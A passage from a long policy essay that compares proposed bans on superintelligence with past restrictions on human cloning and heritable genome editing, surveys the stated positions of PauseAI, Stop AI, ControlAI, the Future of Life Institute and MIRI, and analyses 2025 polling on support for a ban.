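Lawmakers have had more trouble with definitions. In January 1998 a health department spokeswoman said that British law already prohibited reproductive cloning, as Laurance reported in The Independent. But the law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that it did not cover embryos made by cloning. Parliament quickly passed a new ban. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe a newer gap in the laws of Australia and Singapore, which restrict embryos made without a human egg and sperm and so would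 not cover a child conceived from one person's own egg and sperm. A permanent ban on superintelligence could become outdated in the same way if its drafters described today's methods too closely.

The restraint on cloning has probably lasted partly because few people have wanted to clone anyone. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF or to donated eggs and sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different child. Some pet owners pay about $50,000 to have a dog cloned, so some people might pay for human clones too, but probably not many. Scientists have come closer to being able to clone a person. The Witherspoon Council's *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) argued for a ban on both kinds of cloning after researchers had created the first cloned human embryos.

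Demand for research cloning also fell after 2007, when scientists learned to turn adult human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. This removed much of the reason for the dispute that had blocked a federal ban. Tool AI might similarly reduce demand for superintelligence if it provided most of the same cures. But AI companies and governments want superintelligence for much more than medicine.

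Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, and whoever succeeds could make enormous profits. No comparable industry ever lobbied for the right to clone people. Superintelligence could also give a country a decisive military advantage, whereas cloned soldiers would take eighteen years to grow up and would fight no better than the people they were copied from. A country therefore loses almost nothing by banning cloning while its rivals allow it, but each government has reason to fear being the only one to stop developing superintelligence.

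Superintelligence may be easier to detect than cloning, at least for now. A fertility clinic could clone someone in secret, and nobody could tell that the child was a clone without comparing her DNA with that of the person copied. The huge data centres behind the most advanced AI are much easier to find. But a ban on cloning can work despite a few violations, because each would endanger only the child and the women involved. A single secret superintelligence could endanger everyone, so a ban that worked as well as the one on cloning might not be enough.

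## The "unless and until" rule for heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell and then using that embryo or cell to start a pregnancy. The child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on to later generations.

Congress never tested a conditional ban on cloning, but scientists did adopt a conditional rule for heritable editing, which committees have since rewritten several times. The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington in December 2015, when CRISPR, a cheap new editing method, had made edited babies look feasible. The summit's 12 organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met.

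### The 2015 and 2025 wordings

| | Summit organisers, December 2015 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "any clinical use of germline editing" | "the development of superintelligence" |
| Demand | To proceed "would be irresponsible" | "a prohibition" |
| Connecting words | "unless and until" | "not lifted before" |
| Safety condition | "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
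| Public condition | "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" | "strong public buy-in" |

As in the 2025 statement, the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the summit's organisers added a third requirement, regulatory oversight. But "until" suggests eventual permission, and the organisers wanted clinical use "revisited on a regular basis" as science and opinion changed.

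The summit's leaders asked for less than a ban. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* pointed out at the time that they had not even called for a moratorium. But their condition on public support was stricter than the one in the 2025 statement, because consensus means general agreement, while a large majority might count as strong buy-in. They also wanted a separate consensus on each proposed use, so a society could accept editing to prevent Huntington's disease and still refuse editing to make children taller.

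The organisers specified what research a conditional ban on heritable genome editing would allow, a question Dean Ball later asked about superintelligence. They wrote that laboratory research should proceed and could include editing early human embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to establish a pregnancy. An embryo in a dish endangers nobody, and starting a pregnancy is a separate, deliberate step. The line between research and use is much harder to draw for a superintelligence, because it might be dangerous as soon as its developers had trained it.

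### Ten criteria in place of consensus

Fourteen months later, a committee of the two American National Academies that had co-hosted the summit published *Human Genome Editing* (2017), which recommended permitting clinical trials only under ten criteria. These included the absence of reasonable alternatives, a serious disease, good evidence on risks and benefits, and plans to follow the health of later generations. Only one criterion mentioned the public, calling for continued reassessment of benefits and risks with "broad ongoing participation and input by the public". People could therefore comment on a trial but not stop it by disagreeing.

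The National Academies committee noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no legal mandate to consider whether the public thinks a technology is immoral in itself. Legislatures and other public forums would have to discuss that question. This is a good reason not to ask the FDA to look for a societal consensus, but the committee could still have recommended that Congress wait for one.

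Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who had helped organise the 2015 summit, was angry about the change. In *Human germline genome editing*, Baylis (2017) wrote that the committee had "jettisoned" societal consensus "with nary a word". She also doubted that people would agree on the committee's main reason for allowing trials, which was that some parents at risk of passing on a disease want healthy children who are genetically their own. She could more easily imagine a worldwide consensus on editing people to help the species survive, though she did not endorse that.

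Opponents of all heritable editing also felt misled. Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017), in *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, complained that the committee had departed from "a commitment recently made by the National Academies themselves". They work for the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that wants a permanent ban. Their complaint seems fair. The 2015 organisers had expected clinical use to be reconsidered as opinion changed, but they had not said that the condition for judging it could be dropped.

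The committee tried to write criteria that people could accept for different reasons. Its members suggested that opponents of heritable editing might find them strict enough to prevent all trials. Relying on this would have been risky for opponents, because other people would interpret the criteria. Nearly all couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child of their own by testing IVF embryos and implanting an unaffected one. At the report's launch, Lowthorp asked the committee whether somebody with moral objections to embryo testing would count as having no reasonable alternative. Robin Lovell-Badge, a committee member who had helped to organise the 2015 summit, said yes. Under that interpretation, many more couples would qualify for trials than a reader of the criteria would have expected.

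### He Jiankui and the 2019 call for a moratorium

In late November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing it on by washing his sperm. The experiment would therefore have failed the American committee's test of reasonable alternatives, as well as both of the 2015 conditions. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. He has since said the girls are healthy, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025), but he declined to give details.

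Many critics accused He Jiankui of ignoring an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked what consensus they meant. The 2015 organisers had asked for a consensus before anyone went ahead, but had not said everybody already agreed not to. Scientists did not agree. The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing* describes marked differences in what they had published on the subject.

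The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), from the Hong Kong summit, condemned He's work and recalled the 2015 rule. It said the risks were still too great for trials, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Its criteria called for attention to societal effects, which is a much easier condition to meet than consensus.

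In March 2019, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 co-authors, including Baylis, called in the journal Nature for a worldwide moratorium. According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, countries would voluntarily commit to approving clinical use only under certain conditions. They suggested that no country approve any clinical use for about five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, spent about two years in debate, justified the particular use and established that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal restored the requirement for consensus but let each country decide whether its own society had reached it.

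They opposed a permanent ban as "too rigid", and this divided the people who wanted one. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* collects some of the reactions. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, called the proposal "part of a technocratic procedure for manipulating public opinion" so that governments could eventually allow edited babies. The biologist Stuart Newman called the proposal a step backward. He thought animal experiments had already shown that nobody can engineer embryos predictably, and he expected an international framework to end in a decision to "proceed with caution" on something he believed nobody should ever do.

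The Center for Genetics and Society supported the moratorium, but its *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* says that its staff had always wanted a permanent ban and believed careful public deliberation would lead to one. Stop Designer Babies also wanted a permanent ban, but expected people to get used to heritable editing during a pause rather than reject it. A "never" advocate deciding whether to sign a conditional text about superintelligence has to guess whether a pause would lead people to reject the technology or get used to it.

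Other critics thought a moratorium was pointless. Sarah Norcross, the director of the charity that publishes BioNews, said it would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had worked in secret against clear scientific advice.

### From consensus to dialogue

After He's announcement, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, published by the National Academies in September 2020, kept the words "unless and until" but applied them only to the technical condition that scientists could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones. The commission also recommended that a country hold an extensive societal dialogue before allowing clinical use. A dialogue can end in disagreement, so a government could meet this condition and then allow clinical use against the wishes of most of its citizens.

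The organisers of a third summit, held in London in March 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". They considered public debate important, but their minimum conditions no longer included consensus, only reasonable safety and effectiveness, legal approval and rigorous oversight.

In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave the "absence of global ethical consensus" as one reason. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the three groups also wanted stronger legal prohibitions, and no funding or academic credit for researchers who broke them. Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said that scientists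 lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

That November the three organisations restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They wrote that heritable editing must stay off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over several generations. They did not list consensus as a condition. They also called heritable editing "ethically indefensible", which sounds more like "never" than "not yet".

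The safety condition would probably take longer than the ten years to meet. The organisations wanted data from several generations of monkeys, collected over many years. Rhesus monkeys usually first give birth at about four, so the grandchildren of monkeys edited today would be born in eight or nine years, and researchers would then have to follow their health. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) again argued against clinical use for at least the next ten years, to 2036.

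### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025, about ten weeks after the call for a ten-year moratorium, Cathy Tie's company, the Manhattan Project, became the first to announce plans for edited babies. She named it after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Tie told NPR that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions" (Michigan Public, 2025). She later closed the company and started another, Origin Genomics (Center for Genetics and Society, *Q&A*). Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of editing out disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

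If Tie succeeded, she would have met much of what the American committee asked for in 2017, but under the 2015 rule she would still have had to wait for society to agree. Her company's ethics statement limits its work to diseases. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, however, when a journalist asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she answered, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that." She was asked about "never" and answered "not yet", although she added that she had a strong gut reaction to the idea.

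Laboratory work is advancing too. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment that edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, asked for enforceable international rules before anyone moved from research to clinical use.

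The main obstacle to heritable genome editing in the United States is a paragraph in the federal budget. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no trial can legally begin without a review. Congress has to renew the paragraph every year, so it is in effect a ban with a one-year sunset clause. RAFI feared that a five-year ban on cloning would lapse just as the technique became practical, but the budget ban was still in force when Stein wrote in September 2026. It has probably survived partly because Congress has to pass a budget anyway. Tie hopes to get around it by using state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

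### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, by contrast, bans heritable genome editing with no exception for safe edits. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It would therefore forbid even a perfectly safe edit that spared a family from Huntington's disease. The word "aim" leaves room for treatments such as chemotherapy, which can damage a patient's sperm as a side effect.

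Lowthorp and Darnovsky counted 35 countries that had signed the treaty by 2017. Britain and Germany had not signed it. China and the United States are not parties either, so the treaty did not cover He Jiankui's work in China.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued in 2017 that the Council of Europe should not reaffirm the ban in Article 13, because safe editing could spare children from serious disease. The same year, the council's parliamentary assembly described heritable editing as crossing a line that people view as "ethically inviolable". The convention provides for periodic review in light of new science, and by 2022 the council's bioethics committee had re-examined Article 13. It decided to keep the text but clarify some terms, partly to prevent misreadings of how the article applies to research. Even a ban without conditions can therefore be reviewed, but an amendment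 would bind only the governments that accepted it.

### Who changed the public condition

| Date | Who wrote the text | What they required of the public or its representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organisers of the first summit | Broad societal consensus on each use |
| 2017 | Committee of two American academies | Continuing public input |
| 2018 | Organisers of the second summit | Attention to societal effects |
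| 2019 | Lander and co-authors | Broad societal consensus within each country |
| 2020 | International commission | Extensive dialogue before each country decides |
| 2023 | Organisers of the third summit | Legal approval |
| November 2025 | Three gene and cell therapy organisations | Robust governance |

All seven groups kept a safety condition, probably because researchers can measure progress towards it, for example by counting unwanted mutations. The 2015 organisers had not defined societal consensus, and nobody had the job of finding out whether it existed. People disagree deeply about embryos and disability, so a consensus might never come. A committee that wanted to help a few families therefore had an obvious reason to set an easier condition.

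Scientists and ethicists wrote the public condition, and others in their fields weakened it, sometimes with the same people present. No parliament or electorate took part, which was possible because the 2015 text was only advice. But the text gave opponents a standard to appeal to, and the Gender Justice and Disability Rights Coalition still cites the 2015 call for consensus in its principles.

The weaker wording has not visibly changed what doctors do. No government is known to have approved a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and He Jiankui did not wait for approval. National laws have mattered more than the summits' statements. In 2019 the Center for Genetics and Society cited a survey that found bans in at least 29 countries, and thought the true number might be over 50.

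Article 13 may have kept its wording while the 2015 conditions eroded because its ban is permanent, or because it is part of a binding treaty and the 2015 rule had no legal force. We cannot tell which from this one case, and a treaty with the 2015 conditions might have lasted just as well. If the conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence were in a statute, no committee of experts could drop them without persuading a legislature.

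The gene therapy industry also had its own reasons to want a halt. Its companies treat patients without changing the DNA their children inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against that work. In 2019 representatives of a dozen companies signed a letter to the US health secretary supporting a moratorium. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, so they would have much more reason to press for easier conditions for lifting a ban.

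The campaign against superintelligence loosened its safety condition in March 2026, changing "will be done" to "can be done." It did not change its condition about public buy-in.

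## Where the campaign groups stand

Of the main groups campaigning against superintelligence, only Stop AI openly demands a permanent ban. PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI would each let the ban end if certain conditions were met. ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited but has not said for how long.

### PauseAI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter asking for a six-month pause. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

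PauseAI wants a much longer halt than the letter did. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training any system stronger than GPT-4 until people knew how to build such systems safely and "keep them under democratic control". In the 4 February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) called this a "temporary pause" and applied it to "the most powerful general AI systems", but kept both conditions. The group sets no end date, so "temporary" means only that the pause could end.

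Democratic control is a broader condition than the "public buy-in" in the 2025 statement, because it covers who directs superintelligence once it exists as well as whether people want it built. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that even a safe superintelligence would be "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". This is roughly the political condition implied by the argument from concentrated power. The group has not explained how democratic control would work in practice, beyond an international agency that approves large training runs and a treaty signed by every UN member.

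In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI also accepted that alignment might be unsolvable and wrote, "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems." But the group did not say how anyone would establish that alignment is unsolvable. If researchers had failed for fifty years, the problem might be impossible or just very hard, and the pause would continue in either case.

Meindertsma has described a stricter safety condition than the one in the proposal, which does not ask for a proof. He told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI wanted a pause "until AI can be developed provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can give such a guarantee for a superintelligence, Meindertsma's pause would never end.

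PauseAI's current leaders treat the pause as a means to an end. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They chose the pause partly because a movement needs one clear demand. They write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless we know how to keep them ...". This condition leaves out democratic control, though they also complain that AI companies are racing ahead without democratic buy-in.

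In *Theory of Change*, its strategy page, PauseAI asks for a halt until development is safe and "under democratic control". It cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as reasons to think that countries can "ban superhuman AI" too. These are slightly odd precedents for a temporary pause, because hardly anyone expects governments to allow blinding lasers again.

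The national branches do not all speak for the international group. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the British branch's main goal as a global pause regulated by an international AI safety agency. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. Goldman describes a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." Taken literally, this means a pause could never safely end. But protest signs are short, and Elmore may have left out conditions for ending a pause because she had no room for them.

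### Stop AI

In a proposal it was using in September 2025, Stop AI asked governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI". Its main argument is that "we should never build" such an AI because nobody can have experimental evidence that it will "stay safe forever".

The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if people should accept no risk when extinction is possible, an assumption Yampolskiy also makes. The argument covers only experiments, so it does not directly rule out the mathematical guarantee Meindertsma has in mind.

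Stop AI claims that safety is impossible to establish, but even a guarantee of safety might not satisfy the group, because it also has humanist objections. It believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", a principle that even a perfectly safe superintelligence would violate. It also says that general AI would take most jobs, leave many people without a purpose and possibly destroy democracy.

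Stop AI's proposal would also make the ban harder to end. It calls for a new federal agency of AI experts who have no financial interest in the technology and who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. If researchers did find a method of control, the officials judging it would have been chosen partly because they believed no such method could exist. They would be unlikely to change their minds, whereas the 2025 statement makes the end of the ban depend on scientists doing so.

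Stop AI and PauseAI have both set the threshold for dangerous systems at 10²⁵ calculations in training, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would forbid new training runs above that level unless their safety could be guaranteed, while Stop AI would also destroy the models that already exist.

Stop AI would then lower the limit to 10¹² calculations for anything that uses a neural network, the kind of software behind almost all modern AI. An ordinary laptop can do that many in a few seconds. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in 2012, needed several hundred thousand times more. The drafters compare their limit with the speed of IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz in 2011, so they seem to have confused total calculations with calculations per second. They say they want to allow single-purpose tools, but the limit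 as written would ban nearly all of those too.

Stop AI still calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence after losing two of its founders. Guido Reichstadter left in August 2025 during internal disputes, and in November the group expelled Sam Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted its new leader, Matthew Hall. The group's public statement about this, reproduced alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, describes its aim as "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence". The statement ends "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which is probably a promise to keep campaigning and not a policy on AI.

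In January 2026 the post at the top of Stop AI's social media page still called for a "permanent global ban". The following month, Morgan (2026) reported in *Inside the AI resistance* that the group wanted a permanent and binding international ban on both superintelligence and AI that only equals people at most cognitive tasks.

Stop AI's new leaders have changed its message more than its demand. The group used to march behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall thinks people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down", and the group now talks more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Remmelt Ellen, who advises Stop AI, has asked activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027. His own argument does not depend on an early date, since he argues that self-maintaining machines would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable, which could take centuries.

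Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of the group's leadership council, put the emphasis elsewhere when Morgan asked about her goal. She wanted people to demand that billionaires stop building harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to". This is an objection to overruling the public, so it would not apply if the public freely chose superintelligence. It therefore does not require a permanent ban, though Kaufmyn may well support one for other reasons.

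### Why PauseAI and Stop AI separated

PauseAI and the future founders of Stop AI used to work together. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with Kirchner, who was then campaigning under the name "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Kirchner and Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, wanted to break the law as a form of civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out".

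PauseAI US gave the same explanation in November 2025, saying that the two men founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders did not let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. It checks the signs at its protests and assigns someone to keep the crowd from blocking the pavement.

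Stop AI turned to tactics that PauseAI had forbidden. An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group blocking the entrance could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities. In February 2025 members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut. A jury convicted one of them, Kaufmyn, of trespassing and interfering with a business, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Democracy Now! reports that she received a two-week sentence and is probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI.

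The length of the ban does not seem to have caused the split. Elmore and PauseAI US had a reason to stress the lawbreaking, since they were distancing themselves from a group in trouble. But Morgan, who heard Reichstadter's story from him, also describes a disagreement about tactics. PauseAI US agreed to protest beside Kirchner when his slogan was already "No AGI", so the group was apparently willing to work with someone whose demand sounded permanent.

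Supporting a permanent ban does not commit anyone to illegal protest, such as chaining a door shut. Stop AI defends its tactics mainly by saying that the danger is close and that a criminal record does not matter to people who are about to die. A PauseAI member who expects superintelligence next year could use the same argument to justify breaking the law for a temporary pause. Someone who wants a permanent ban but expects superintelligence in 2080 would have plenty of time to use legal methods, such as writing to Congress.

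Relations between the camps have remained poor. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) reports that Stop AI had criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky and that one of its protesters had shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Both men want development halted. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence or to use tactics that undermine its long-term aims. They do not require allies to agree on how long the ban should last.

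### ControlAI and the twenty years

ControlAI lobbies politicians and does not organise demonstrations. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wrote *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, with several colleagues in 2024. In the first phase, countries would pass laws and create institutions strong enough to "prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". In the second, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between countries or a rogue project. In the third, scientists would develop a proper science of intelligence and use it to build transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) under human control.

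The twenty years in *A Narrow Path* are an estimate of how long the first set of measures would work, and the paper does not propose that governments lift the controls in 2044. It also does not clearly promise superintelligence at the end, because AI could transform society while remaining well short of it. The plan is still more hopeful than a ban alone. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, that it was meant to help humanity survive superintelligence and then flourish.

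ControlAI's next plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, made persuading lawmakers the main task. It cited *A Narrow Path* as its groundwork and aimed to apply "the standards of high-risk industries" to AI. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power mostly operate under licences, so the phrase suggests regulation that includes a way to get permission. The British bill that ControlAI drafted in 2026 contains no procedure for permitting superintelligence.

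Miotti's 2026 articles are about starting a ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 24 June 2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution" because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep people in control. Under his proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and join other countries in a treaty. Treaty members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti wants them to act soon because, within a few years, better algorithms and chips might make secret development impossible to detect.

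"In sight" suggests a "not yet" position, since a solution could one day appear. But Miotti added that even if a brilliant scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. So a technical solution would not be enough for him unless governments could also make everybody use it. He did not say whether he would lift the ban if they could. He also wrote that superintelligent systems would not be tools but agents that people could not control. If he means that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, his view is close to that of people who think it can never be made safe.

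Miotti returned to the subject in *Time* magazine on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

ControlAI now words its proposal as an open-ended ban. Neither the bill nor Miotti's June article mentions the earlier figure of twenty years. The change is smaller than it looks, because that figure was not an expiry date. In these texts, ControlAI also no longer describes what might come afterwards, which makes it harder to tell whether it still expects anything to follow. It has not publicly adopted the "never" position.

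ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which it asks British politicians to support, is milder than the bill. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban or a length of time. Its supporters include the Bishop of Hereford, who wants a moratorium until machines can have wisdom and love.

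Another supporter, the former defence secretary Des Browne, used both kinds of wording together. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he called for preventing superintelligence "outright". In the next sentence he said this was why he had signed the 2025 statement, which he described as a prohibition "until" there was scientific consensus and public consent. He evidently used "outright" to mean that the ban should be complete, not that it should be permanent.

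### The Future of Life Institute and MIRI

The Future of Life Institute's official position is conditional in both its main texts, the October 2025 statement ("not lifted before") and the March 2026 declaration ("prohibited until"). According to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), the declaration came out of a meeting of about 90 people in New Orleans that January, and more than 40 organisations backed it. Aguirre takes the same position in his book. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has also used arguments that would rule out even a safe superintelligence.

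MIRI's official position is also "not yet", and its leaders mostly share it. The title of its proposed agreement refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies there could be a right time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about the proposal, MIRI's Aaron Scher said the world might need "a lot of time" to learn how to align AI. He contrasted this with plans for American companies to race ahead of China and then use their lead, which might be only a couple of months, to solve the safety problems.

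MIRI wants governments to do more than prepare for a halt. Its researchers are working on proposals for countries that only want to keep the option of shutting down AI research later. But in the notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting. They think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time to act.

### Newer groups

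David Krueger launched Evitable in late 2025 to "inform and organize the public" about the risks of AI to society. Transformer's guide gives no position on how long a ban should last. *Stop AI*, a newsletter essay apparently by Krueger and unconnected to the group of that name, argues that no plan for staying in control of superhuman AI is reliable and proposes an "indefinite global pause". An indefinite pause has no fixed end, so the proposal is compatible with his wish to settle the technical and social questions first.

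Stop the AI Race, which has held marches in San Francisco in 2026, demands that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier development if all the other major laboratories credibly do the same. Sloan joined a march on 11 July because this demand was unusually precise (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). It sets a condition for starting a pause but leaves open how long the pause would last and what would end it. Members of Stop AI took part in a March protest held under the Stop the AI Race name, although they want much more than a pause.

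| Group | Target | Duration | Condition for lifting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI | "Temporary pause" with no fixed length (February 2025) | Knowing how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control | Catastrophe or extinction |
| Stop AI | Superintelligence and general AI | "Permanent" (January 2026) | None | Nobody can show that it will stay safe for ever |
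| ControlAI | AI able to overpower or evade the state | Open-ended (September 2026); the 2024 plan aimed to hold it off for 20 years | None stated | Extinction and national security |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | No fixed length | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in (October 2025) | Loss of control, extinction, and losses of work, freedom and dignity |
| MIRI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Suggested: proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a single monitored project | Extinction |
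| Stop the AI Race | Frontier models | Not stated | Not stated | The race between companies |

The groups with conditional positions would not all drop their objections at the same time. If one company had a design for a superintelligence that nearly all scientists considered safe and most of the public wanted, the design would meet the Future of Life Institute's two conditions. PauseAI would still object because a single company would control the system, and MIRI's suggested conditions would require the company to hand the work to an internationally monitored project. Stop AI would oppose the system no matter who controlled it. ControlAI would have to work out its position.

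## Public opinion and the messages of a mixed coalition

The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence banned until there is strong public buy-in, and it has commissioned much of the polling on whether that buy-in exists. When it released its October 2025 statement, it announced that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, but almost half of that 64% had given a different answer, that nobody should ever develop it.

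### The two answers inside the 64%

The polling firm interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and added that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. It described "expert-level AI" as working on its own and matching skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Respondents then said how, if at all, they wanted companies to develop each kind.

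Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the separate shares for superhuman AI, and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports those for expert-level AI.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
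| A middle group that the firm called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

For superhuman AI, "not yet" led "never" by four points. The margin of error on that gap is about 3.5 points, so the two answers were close to tied.

The share of people who answered "never" was nearly twice as high for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI, while the share who gave a conditional answer was lower. People apparently become more absolute as the AI becomes more capable. A permanent ban on AI that only matches human experts would have much less support, since fewer than one in five Americans chose "never" for it.

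A respondent who chose "never" might object to superintelligence however safe it was, doubt that anyone could confirm its safety, or just want to express strong disapproval. We cannot tell which of these is most common from the reasons that respondents as a whole accepted. Among all respondents, 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% accepted each of two other reasons, that it would replace human decision-making and that it would concentrate power in whoever created it. Confirmed safety would address the risk of extinction but not necessarily the other two concerns. Since 67% also thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, at least 33% must have accepted both that reason and the extinction reason.

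In the institute's press release, Hardin left out the "never" share and described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Someone who says "never" does oppose development before scientists agree, but most readers would have concluded that all of the 64% would accept superintelligence afterwards. Max Tegmark added that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes people who were unsure and people content to leave the matter to normal business.

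### How the answers on offer change the result

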